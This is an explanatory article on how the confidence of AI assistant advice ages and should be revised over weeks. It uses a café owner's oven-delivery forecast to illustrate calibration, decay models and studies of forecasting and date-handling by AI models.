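# Dating, decaying and revising the confidence of AI advice that people act on over weeks

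## Why advice that is used for weeks needs a dated confidence

People ask AI assistants for advice that they then follow for weeks, such as when to book, what to order or whether to wait. The assistant answers from the facts it has that day, and the answer stays in the chat as written when some of those facts later change. A dated confidence is meant to address this by giving a probability along with the day the assistant formed it and the date of the newest evidence behind it. Most of what researchers know about how such probabilities age and how to revise them comes from human forecasters and from weather and climate forecasts. Tests on AI assistants are newer and usually cover only part of the task.

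A café owner, for example, has ordered an oven and plans to open on 15 April. On 1 March she asks an assistant whether the oven will arrive before then, and the assistant gives an 85% chance. Until 1 April she can reserve a backup oven for €2,000. Opening without an oven would cost her €8,000. At 85% it makes sense to wait, because reserving the backup is worth €2,000 only if the chance of arrival drops below 75%.

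Her one piece of advice has four dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Newest evidence: the supplier writes that the oven is on schedule |
| 1 March | Answer: the assistant gives 85% |
| 1 April | Decision: last day to reserve the backup |
| 15 April | Outcome: the café opens, with or without the oven |

The last of these is also the horizon, the date by which the claim behind the advice will turn out true or false. The evidence was five days old when the assistant answered, and it will be 36 days old when the owner has to decide. She loses nothing by waiting that month, but she gains from it only if the figure she uses on 1 April takes account of what happened in the meantime.

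### What goes wrong when only the answer is kept

Suppose the owner comes back on 30 March and the only record of the advice is "85%, no need to reserve". If the supplier announced a two-week delay on 12 March, the record doesn't show that the 85% predates it. She and the assistant may both read the figure as current.

The closest tests of this use appointments instead of probabilities. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a saved conversation about a scheduled event, such as a medical check-up or a visa interview, along with notes on how to prepare. The user then returned and asked how to plan the evening. The researchers changed only the date. In 40 matched cases where the model had looked up the date, every reply correctly treated the event as upcoming on the day before it. Thirty days after the event, 17 of the 40 replies still treated it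 as upcoming.

Su and colleagues also examined 346 replies, all from after the event, in which the model's reasoning was visible. In 116 of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare, so ignorance of the date does not explain the error. The error was about as common four months after the event as one month after. Giving the model today's date, the event's date and a statement that the event was in the past reduced the error from 73 of 123 matched cases to none. Error rates also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in most cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none, so the fault looks fixable. The dialogues were synthetic and in Chinese, and the study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

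A test with a wider range of models supports the same conclusion. In one scenario from *Before You Continue* (2026), a patient has a tooth extraction under sedation at 11:30 and may drink clear fluids only until two hours before. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The right reply is not to drink it, because the cut-off was 9:30. When asked directly how much time had passed, 13 models from eight developers were correct in 92.4% of cases, but they caught only 30.5% of the violations in ordinary requests like the patient's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, and no other model caught half. When the conversation had no timestamps to show whether the rule still applied, the models asked for the missing time in just 3.7% of replies. This matters most for ordinary users because, according to *Before You Continue*, most common chatbots do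 not add timestamps to messages. An outdated probability is probably harder to notice than a broken rule of this kind, because it has no sharp cut-off.

A date stamp would help, but it may not be enough. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested four open models on 50 cases in which official guidance had been valid and was later replaced. Each model saw the same old guidance twice, once with a question date on which it still applied and once with a later date. Changing the date alone changed the answers only a little. When the text also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, the two larger models switched their answers almost every time: Qwen2.5-72B in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Both models are old, and newer ones may read dates better. Still, the finding suggests that the café owner's record should include how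 long the 85% is good for as well as when the assistant formed it. No authority will publish an expiry date for her oven forecast, so the assistant has to supply one, such as the day the supplier is due to ship.

### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, for how likely a claim is to be true. The 85% means that the oven arrives in time in about 85 of 100 cases like this one. A single late oven does not prove the figure wrong, because an 85% forecast implies about 15 late ovens in 100.

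Researchers therefore judge probabilities over many claims. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things prove true: a well-calibrated assistant that says 85% on a hundred occasions is right on about 85 of them. The Brier score can also be worked out for a single forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For the oven:

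- if it arrives in time, (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225
- if it does not, (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225

Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some studies add the squared gaps for both outcomes, "arrives" and "does not arrive", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

A confidence figure that was well calibrated on the day of the advice can be unfit for use a month later. Imagine 100 café owners who are all told on 1 March that their ovens have an 85% chance of arriving in time. By 1 April, 60 of them have a shipping notice, and their chance has risen to 97%. The other 40 have heard nothing, and their chance has fallen to 67%. About 58 of the first group and 27 of the second will get their ovens in time, so the March figure is still perfectly calibrated across all 100 owners, although it is now wrong for each of them. Updating the figures improves the average Brier score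 from about 0.128 to about 0.106. The update is also worth money to the 40 owners without a notice, because at 67% they should reserve the backup.

### How likely, how movable, how old

"I'm fairly confident it will arrive" could be about the oven, the forecast or how fresh the evidence is. Users easily confuse these meanings, and an assistant that offers only a single phrase gives them no way to distinguish them.

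The 85% measures how likely the claim is, not how much that estimate could still change. Suppose the supplier will confirm shipping dates on 20 March. The owner then knows that her figure will soon rise or fall substantially, so she should wait for the confirmation before deciding. If the same 85% is instead based on the supplier's long delivery record, and no further news will come until the van arrives, she gains nothing by waiting and can decide today.

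Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish probability from confidence in intelligence analysis. Probability is the analyst's estimate that a statement is true. Confidence is the degree to which the analyst believes there is a sound basis for that estimate, and they split it into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. Two analysts can both give a candidate a 50% chance of winning, one after a rigorous study that shows an even race and the other without having looked. An analyst can also be almost sure of a statement but have low confidence in the basis for it. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled briefing President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected Syrian reactor. He had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts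 could not find the programme's other parts, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence, and Bush decided against a strike.

In classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence has no direct role in a choice. If the owner had to decide this minute, an 85% based on little evidence would lead to the same action as an 85% based on a lot of it. Responsiveness matters to her because she can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser also found that people can handle these distinctions when offered them. National security professionals took all three aspects of confidence into account when they judged high-stakes decisions, and untrained people recruited online could tell the three apart in their own political forecasts. It is unclear whether users of a chat assistant would do as well with a short line of text.

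Their list does not include age, which can't be inferred from the other two. A month-old estimate of how often this supplier delivers late is probably still good, but an estimate from yesterday evening may be useless if the tracking page changed overnight. From the date, the owner can judge how much could have happened since, but she also needs to know what kind of claim it is to judge whether that matters.

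### Decay and revision

Between 1 March and 1 April, the assistant may change its 85% confidence for two different reasons, decay and revision. Decay is a change due to time passing without a fresh check, while revision is a change due to new evidence or an error the assistant has found.

Confidence in the 85% decays if nobody has looked at the order since 1 March. By 25 March, the assistant should stand behind the figure less firmly than it did on the first day, and how far the figure should shift depends on the kind of claim. If the supplier writes on 12 March that a part is late and the assistant lowers the figure to 60%, that is a revision. It is also a revision if the assistant discovers that it misread "30 working days" as 30 calendar days, even though nothing about the oven has changed.

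Silence is awkward because it counts as evidence only if someone has checked for news. Suppose the supplier promised a shipping notice by 20 March. If the assistant searches the owner's mail on 21 March and finds no notice, the absence is evidence, and lowering the figure is a revision. If nobody searched, the notice may be there unread, and the assistant can only let the figure decay with time.

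The owner's next step depends on whether the confidence decayed or was revised. It makes sense to check the order after decay, while a revision may be reason to pay the €2,000. If an assistant wrote "the chance is now 78%" without giving the reason, she would not know whether something had happened to her oven or the assistant just hadn't looked for three weeks.

### What assistants can do about it in late 2026

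A few years ago this would have been mostly theoretical, because chatbots could not look things up or remember the conversation. By late 2026 the large consumer assistants can search, remember and run scheduled tasks, though with limits that matter here.

Live search supplies the new evidence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question would benefit from current information. It also warns that results can be outdated and advises users to check when a source was published. A search on 30 March can still return evidence from February.

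Memory features can carry old advice into new conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions once that a deadline has moved, and Claude takes the change into account in the next conversation. Users on paid plans can also have Claude search their past chats. By default Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, so medical advice, which people may follow for months, is less likely to carry over. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, and a percentage with two dates attached is the kind of detail it could lose.

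Memories also go stale. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that rewrites a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that the user went there in July 2026. On a measure that Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* calls long-term accuracy, the company reported a rise from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. However, the rewritten Singapore note could be wrong, because the user may have cancelled the trip. Su and colleagues saw signs of the same kind of assumption in their tests. Once the models knew that an appointment had passed, 102 of 189 replies contained wording associated with completion, some of it hedged, although no record showed whether the user had attended. An assistant that assumed on 16 April that the oven had arrived would make the same mistake.

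Scheduled tasks let the assistant return to a question without a user prompt. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude can run research hourly, daily or weekly on paid plans, even while the user's computer is asleep. Google's agent Gemini Spark can watch a mailbox or a news topic, but *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes its monitors as not ideal for time-critical tasks. In July 2026 Google did not yet offer Spark in the European Economic Area, where a café owner who pays in euros most likely lives.

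ChatGPT comes closest to her case. The sample request in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* is "Let me know when my package is delivered", which ChatGPT turns into an hourly check of the user's Gmail. A free account allows three active tasks and one run a day, which is frequent enough for a decision a month away. But a delivery alert would not warn her if the oven were late, and 1 April would pass with no message. She needs a task set for 28 March that checks whether the oven has shipped and compares the result with the 85% from 1 March. She should also keep the chat, because deleting or archiving it pauses the task.

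## Stating confidence on the day of the advice

If the assistant writes "You don't need a backup, I'm 85% sure", the café owner will struggle to update that in April. The 85% belongs to a recommendation, and nobody can check on 15 April whether a recommendation happened. The assistant can avoid the problem by taking seven steps when it first gives the advice:

1. Split the recommendation into the claims it rests on.
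2. Word each claim so that anyone can later judge it true or false.
3. Set the horizon.
4. Start from a base rate.
5. Give a number.
6. Name the events that would change the number.
7. Set a date to check again.

### Claims that somebody can check later

The advice "Don't reserve the backup" rests on the claims that the new oven will arrive before the café opens, that it will work once it is there, and that the costs and the reservation deadline are as stated. Only the first two need a forecast, because the assistant can look up the deadline and the price of the backup, and the owner has estimated the loss from opening without an oven.

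Splitting the advice up can expose a weak point that a single figure hides. Suppose the new oven needs an electrician, while the backup just plugs in. If the electrician has a 95% chance of finishing on time once the oven is there, the chance of a working oven on opening day is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, and it still makes sense to wait. If the electrician is busy and that chance is only 85%, the result is about 72%. The owner should then reserve the backup, although the delivery is as likely as before. (From here on, the example assumes that the fitting is no problem.)

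Researchers who test forecasts have to word their questions carefully because they score hundreds of answers and can't argue about each one. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked AI models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. Every question gives the date of the newest evidence the model may use, a separate deadline for the event and a rule for deciding the outcome. One question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots on 9 September. A win in overtime counts as yes, a tie counts as no, and the question stays open if the game is postponed.

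"The oven will arrive in time" is a loose claim because it leaves unclear whether an oven counts if it comes without its door, or if the courier leaves it at a depot across town on 14 April. A better wording is "The supplier delivers the ordered oven, complete and undamaged, to the café before it opens on 15 April." Both cases now count as no. The deadline is also part of the sentence, so the owner keeps it when she copies the claim into her notes.

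Even when a question is worded well, the model may not answer it as worded. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. In the research traces they examined, the models found a production timeline of several months for one gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. The models missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a fast track. An assistant could make the same mistake with the oven by relying on the supplier's lead time for a different one.

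### Why a recommendation has no single probability

The owner's 75% threshold is a break-even probability, at which reserving the backup and not reserving it have the same expected cost. Reserving costs C, the price of the backup, whether or not the oven is late. If opening without an oven would lose the owner L, not reserving has an expected cost of L times the chance that the oven is late. The two costs are equal when the chance that the oven arrives on time is 1 − C/L.

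The forecast and the break-even probability can move independently:

| Loss without an oven | Break-even | Chance of arrival | Expected cost of not reserving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 50% | 60% | €1,600 | Don't reserve |
| €8,000 | 75% | 85% | €1,200 | Don't reserve |
| €40,000 | 95% | 90% | €4,000 | Reserve for €2,000 |

"Don't reserve" is therefore right at 60% for one owner and wrong at 90% for another. The same goes for advice such as "order from A". A supplier with a 60% chance of delivering on time may be the best choice if it is cheap and a delay does little harm, but 90% may be too low if one late delivery would bankrupt the business.

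The assistant should give the probability that the oven will arrive in time, with the break-even figure next to it. If the owner later takes a large booking for opening week, she would lose more if the oven were missing. She can then redo the decision herself, without a new forecast.

### From a base rate to a number

A base rate is how often things of this kind happen, before anything particular to the case is known. If 32 of the supplier's last 40 ovens arrived by the promised date, the assistant starts at 80%. The email of 24 February is only mildly good news, because a supplier will also write "on schedule" about some ovens that arrive late. It might justify raising the confidence to 85%, but hardly to 95%.

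Much of a forecast's accuracy can come from the base rate. In an earlier run, Wang and colleagues used 300 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The answer was yes in 22% of cases. Always answering 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three recent models scored between 0.15 and 0.17 without search, and slightly under 0.15 with a news archive. This comparison favors the base rate, since nobody knows in advance how many answers will be yes. Still, an assistant that ignores base rates misses a large improvement that takes little effort.

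Relying only on the base rate can be just as harmful. Models were asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Without search, they extrapolated from a long run of holds and put the probability of another at 60% to 83%. With search, they found a split vote at the bank, guidance from its governor and rising inflation, and every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less. The bank then raised the rate.

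The result should be a number, because words are too coarse for a decision with a break-even point. US intelligence analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It ties each likelihood term to a range, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Defined ranges are much better than undefined words, but "likely" still covers both 60%, when the café owner should reserve the backup, and 78%, when the owner should wait.

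### How far the figure may still move

The owner cannot tell from the 85% alone whether she will know more by 1 April. Friedman and Zeckhauser say an analyst should ask what values the probability might take at a later date, given the time and resources available for finding out more. Some questions stay open however long people study them, so a probability can be uncertain and still unlikely to change.

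Their example is the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, when officials first told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked for other ways to find out. Estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there never converged. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and the agency's deputy director said 60%. By spring 2011 the officials had run out of workable ways to learn more, while each week of delay raised the risk that the people in the compound would notice or leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the decisive factor was the prospect of learning more, the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed.

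The oven's supplier has promised a shipping notice, so the prospect of learning more is good. In the example of the 100 owners, the April figures were 97% with a notice and 67% without. With a 60% chance of a notice, their weighted average is 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 67% = 85%, which matches today's figure. If they averaged 75%, either today's figure or one of the April figures would be wrong.

The owner can also work out how much waiting for the notice is worth. If she decided today not to reserve, her expected cost would be 15% of €8,000, or €1,200. If she waits, she has a 60% chance of getting the notice, which leaves an expected cost of €240, and a 40% chance of not getting it and paying €2,000 for the backup. Her expected cost is then €944, which is €256 less than if she decided today.

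Intelligence analysts routinely name in advance the events that would change their judgments. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks them to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter a judgment if detected, and to note the age of their sources as a possible cause of uncertainty. It also expects them to explain any change of judgment in later reports, which is much easier when the first report named the indicators.

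In an experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, 223 national security professionals read scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the probability and what the analysts said about their confidence. Whether the analysts expected further study to change their estimate affected the professionals' willingness to delay about twice as much as it affected their other answers, such as whether they supported the action.

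The same experiment suggests that people may delay a decision when sources conflict, even if waiting is unlikely to help. When the analysts did not expect to learn more, the professionals' willingness to delay averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale if the analysts disagreed with one another, compared with 4.31 if there was little disagreement. An assistant that reports conflicting sources should therefore also say whether waiting is likely to settle the conflict.

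### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

A sentence such as "I have high confidence that the oven will probably arrive" can lead the reader to merge two judgments. ODNI prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, reported that even senior readers asked questions that showed confusion when assessments combined the two.

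A single confidence level merges the three aspects of confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish. When 1,000 people in their online experiment rated all three, the ratings were identical only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases they differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. A short description of the evidence is clearer than the label "medium confidence".

With all seven steps done, the assistant's message of 1 March could read:

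> As of 1 March, there is an 85% chance that the supplier delivers your oven, complete and undamaged, before you open on 15 April. I base this on the supplier's last 40 deliveries and its email of 24 February, which are good evidence about the supplier in general but thin evidence about your order. The supplier has promised a shipping notice by 20 March. The chance will rise to about 97% if you have the notice by 1 April and fall to about 67% if you don't. With your costs, the backup is worth reserving if the chance is below 75%, so I wouldn't reserve it yet. I suggest checking again on 28 March.

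The check date falls after the notice is due and leaves the owner four days to phone the supplier before the reservation closes. A message this long suits a decision worth thousands of euros. For a cheap or reversible choice, the probability and the check date are probably enough.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the version of 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of that version's five core values is honesty and transparency. This includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

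On a broad reading, that covers old advice as well as new. An assistant that repeats the 85% on 30 March without checking the order would not be truthful about its uncertainty. The new version also has a subsection on context, which covers how a model should use conversations and memories. Newsroom America describes its purpose as understanding people's intentions and preferences. Whether a remembered forecast still holds is a different problem, since the owner's oven may be held up in a warehouse even if her wishes haven't changed.

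Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revised Model Spec similar to the previous version in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Advice that was sound when given but has since become outdated is arguably one of those hard cases.

### How well stated probabilities match outcomes

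A rule about honesty helps only if the model's stated probabilities roughly match how often events happen. Wang and colleagues recently sorted each model's forecasts into ten bands and compared the average stated probability in each band with the share of events that happened. With search, the average gap was 5.8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate.

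Some of that gap is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all ten bands equally would show a gap of about six points over 287 questions. GPT-6 Astra's result is close to that, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder to attribute to chance. An error of 11 points could matter to the café owner. If ovens arrive only 74% of the time when the assistant says 85%, she should reserve the backup. The average gap doesn't show whether a model is overconfident at 85%, so she can't use it to correct the assistant's estimate.

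A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often. The best Brier score in the test was about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models on average did worse than a constant 50%, both with and without search. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave probabilities between 72% and 99%, in line with the industry's forecasts, but the film took $43.1 million. More searching could not have fixed this, because every published forecast was too high.

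These questions covered fields such as finance, politics and sport, where public evidence is plentiful. There is little public evidence about a small firm's oven order, so calibration there could be worse. But the questions had a median horizon of 62 days, close to the café owner's 45.

### Whether forecasts get better as the outcome approaches

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet real money on events. Each model forecast each market at five points between its opening and close, both with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models did not see the market price.

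Lee and colleagues scored each model against that price using the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive result means the model beat the market. With search, four models did so just after the markets opened, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. Just before the close, every model scored below −0.7, which means its Brier score was more than 1.7 times the market's.

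In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They asked three models questions whose answers were already known, and hid all evidence from after a simulated date. The models picked the right answer about 62% to 65% of the time when that date fell in the first third of the period before the outcome, and about 77% to 80% of the time when it was one day before the outcome.

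The results are compatible, because Chi and colleagues measured raw accuracy while Lee and colleagues measured skill relative to a market that was also improving. Suppose that early on the market's Brier score is 0.20 and the model's is 0.18, which gives the model a skill of +0.10. Near the end, the market's score is 0.05 and the model's is 0.09. The model's error has halved, but its skill has fallen to −0.80 because the market improved faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices may reflect few traders, so a model with web access could find something the market has missed.

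Neither trend shows how far to trust an 85% confidence stated six weeks ahead, because the skill score depends on the market and raw accuracy counts a correct answer at 55% the same as one at 95%. Chi and colleagues also concluded that the models often found relevant evidence but struggled to turn it into calibrated probabilities.

Search is usually worth using, though it can mislead. In Lee and colleagues' test, it improved every model's overall score but made results worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint. The largest loss they highlight was in politics, where GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search but fell to −0.484 with it. In Wang and colleagues' test, the newer models all gained from search overall, but each lost accuracy in at least one subject area. Models with web search once gave too much weight to a launch window for an Indian space mission that had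 circulated on social media, and too little to newer official guidance that pointed to a later date. For the oven, a recent message from the supplier should count for more than an older forum post about fast deliveries, however specific the post is.

The café owner has no market to consult, so the rise in raw accuracy is the more relevant finding for her. A forecast on 28 March should be better than the one on 1 March if the assistant looks for new evidence. By then, though, somebody else may have better information than the assistant. Lee and colleagues propose that a model should choose between forecasting directly, searching first and deferring to the market. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market price by more than 20 points, its forecast was more accurate in 80.9% of cases where the price was close to 50%, but in only 19.8% where the price implied near certainty. For the oven,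 the closest equivalent to a market is the courier's tracking page. Once the courier has collected the oven and given a delivery date, the assistant should normally start from that date instead of its own estimate.

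## How confidence should age when nobody has checked

Suppose the café owner comes back to the chat on 1 April, her last day to reserve, and nobody has checked anything since 1 March. How much confidence the assistant should still have depends on the kind of claim, so adjusting every confidence figure by the same rule will get some of them wrong. The backup oven's €2,000 price may have gone up for good. A coffee grinder that the wholesaler had in stock may have sold out and come back in. The new oven isn't due yet, and a month without checking doesn't make its arrival any less likely.

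### Facts that may lapse

A price, a rule or a software version holds until something replaces it, and the old one usually doesn't return. The assistant can age its confidence in such a fact by multiplying its original confidence by the chance that the fact has lasted this long. Suppose it was 95% sure on 1 March that the backup cost €2,000, and prices like this one have an 80% chance of lasting a month. By 1 April its confidence should be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The remaining 24% consists of a 5% chance that the assistant had the price wrong from the start and a 19% chance that it had the price right but the price has since changed.

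Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced this method for question-answering systems with outdated knowledge. They trained a small language model to predict how long a fact stays true, using the dates on which one answer replaced another in a public database. In their regression version, the model predicts a single duration, and the system keeps its full confidence until that duration has passed, then drops it to zero. In the classification version, the model assigns a probability to each of 13 possible durations, and the system multiplies its confidence by the total probability of all durations at least as long as the time elapsed. The 80% in the example is one such total.

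Zhang and Choi tested both versions on two systems that had learned answers from 2018, asking them 322 questions whose correct answers were those of 2021. Nearly half of the answers had changed, and accuracy fell from 36–38% to about 17%. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap a system could achieve if it knew exactly which answers had changed.

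| System | No ageing | Regression | Classification | Changes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, answers from memory | 26.5 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| DPR, looks up a 2018 Wikipedia | 43.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 17.2 |

The classification version did better even though the regression version predicted durations slightly more accurately. A single predicted duration can't express uncertainty about when a fact will change. If a price is predicted to last five weeks, the assistant's confidence is still 95% after four weeks and zero after six. Predicting a duration for each fact also helped. When Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by the same amount for every answer, keeping the total reduction the same, the gaps were 18.0 and 25.9 points. But ageing mainly corrected the overall level of confidence, and T5's confidence scores didn't become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

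The test covered only one gap of three years, and both systems are far weaker than today's assistants. The method also ignores how long a fact had already been true when the system answered, which later work suggests is a mistake. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, estimated ageing rates from the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and from 1,163 simulated patient records. In every group of facts except chemotherapy drugs, the longer a value had stood, the less likely it was to be replaced. Confidence in a price that has held for three years should therefore fall more slowly than confidence in one the dealer set last week.

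Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) only sorts questions into those with lasting answers and those whose answers change. In most subjects, it treats a fact as established if it has not changed for 20 to 30 years, so an assistant could leave its confidence in such facts alone. *Chronocept* (2025) instead describes a statement's validity as a curve over time, which can rise as well as fall. That would suit a price list that takes effect next Monday. Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, asked models to spot later remarks that change how long a statement will hold. If the dealer mentions a new catalogue for April, the €2,000 price is still correct but will probably expire sooner than the assistant assumed.

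### States that can switch back

Stock levels, road closures and waiting lists change in both directions. Suppose the assistant was 95% sure on 1 March that the wholesaler had the grinder in stock. If it sells out, it may be back a few weeks later, so the chance that it is in stock never falls to zero. It drifts towards the base rate, which here is the share of the time that the grinder is in stock:

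p(t) = b + (p₀ − b)e^(−λt)

In this formula, p₀ is the confidence on the first day, b is the base rate, t is the time since then and λ is how fast confidence drifts toward the base rate. If the grinder is in stock 30% of the time and λ is 0.05 a week, confidence after six weeks is 0.30 + 0.65 × e^(−0.3), or about 78%. The gap between confidence and the base rate halves roughly every 14 weeks.

The speed λ is the rate at which the grinder sells out plus the rate at which it comes back into stock. Here those rates are 0.035 and 0.015 a week, so on average the grinder stays in stock for about 29 weeks and out of stock for about 67. An assistant with a record of past stock levels could estimate both rates directly.

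Treating the grinder like a price makes little difference over short periods. Multiplying 95% by the chance that it has not sold out gives 77% after six weeks, compared with 78% under the rule that allows for restocking. After a year, the first rule gives 15% and the second gives 35%, because the grinder has had time to sell out and be restocked.

The figure shouldn't drift towards 50% either, because the assistant knows that the grinder is usually out of stock, and 50% is right only for someone who knows nothing about it. For the same reason, an old figure sometimes has to go up. If the assistant had been 95% sure on 1 March that the grinder was *out* of stock, the chance of finding one would rise from 5% to about 11% in six weeks without any news.

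### Forecasts of a dated event

The 85% for the oven already allows for everything that might happen before 15 April. It shouldn't fall just because nobody has looked, since today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later (the martingale property). On 1 April that average is still 85%, because nobody has opened the mail that may contain the shipping notice. Unlike on 1 March, a quick check would now show the owner whether 97% or 67% applies.

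Once somebody has checked and found that an event hasn't happened yet, that is evidence, and the assistant can work out how much to change its estimate. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a safety inspector will visit the café within 60 days. Suppose also that the chance of a visit on each day stays the same for as long as none has happened, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The chance of no visit in 60 days is 40%, so the chance of no visit in 30 days is the square root of 0.40, or about 63%. After 30 days without a visit, the chance of one in the remaining 30 days is therefore about 37%.

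| Days without a visit | Chance of a visit in the time left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 45 | 20% |

If the owner was away for those 30 days and doesn't know whether the inspector came, the figure stays at 60%, made up of a 37% chance that the visit has already happened and a 23% chance that it will happen before the deadline. A forecast can also become more likely when nothing happens. The chance of *no* visit within the 60 days starts at 40% and rises to 63% if the owner knows that the inspector didn't come in the first 30.

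A constant hazard suits events that could happen on any day, such as an unannounced inspection, a breakdown or a resignation, but not a scheduled delivery. Applied to the oven, it would cut the 85% to about 45% by 1 April just because no oven had arrived, and the owner would pay €2,000 for a backup. But an oven that has just shipped hasn't arrived by then either, and its chance is 97%. For scheduled events, the assistant should check whether the steps due by now, such as the shipping notice, have happened, and ignore the lack of other news.

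### Where the rates come from

All three rules require an estimate of how fast things change, and the assistant rarely has one. Medicine has some of the best measurements, because researchers have tracked published advice until new evidence made it outdated. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) tracked 100 systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials. It counted a review as due for an update if, for example, a main result gained or lost statistical significance, an effect changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm appeared. Half of the reviews went at least 5.5 years without becoming due for an update. Reviews of heart and circulation topics became due at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

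Advice can age much faster when a field is changing. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it. The median was 335 days for recommendations on drugs and 775 days for those on other treatments.

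If an assistant assumes a constant hazard, it can use a median lifetime M to estimate the chance that a conclusion still holds after time t, which is 2^(−t/M). After six weeks, that chance is about 92% for a drug recommendation of this kind and about 99% for a systematic review. Age alone is therefore unlikely to invalidate well-founded medical advice within six weeks, except in a fast-moving field.

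The medical studies also show why a claim's age should be counted from when its evidence was gathered. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, 4% of the reviews showed a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, but 15% did within a year of publication. In 7%, the signal had appeared before publication, because so much time had passed since the search. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, the protocol for a study of clinical guidelines, likewise counts a recommendation's life from the start of the original search. For the café owner, any claim that rests on the supplier's email began to age on 24 February, not on 1 March.

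Deciding what should count as a fact expiring is harder. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of reviews by the medical research network Cochrane, found that only 3% to 9% of updates changed both results and conclusions. Confidence in advice would therefore fall far too fast if the rate were based on how often new evidence appears. The owner needs to know how often a change would lead her to act differently, which a €20 rise in the price of the backup would not do.

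Real lifetimes don't always follow a smooth curve either. Half of the NICE recommendations were still in place after 739 days but only a quarter after 781, when a constant hazard would have left 48%. NICE withdrew many of the recommendations about running health services, so it probably retired large groups of them at once. Prices can also change together when a dealer issues a new list.

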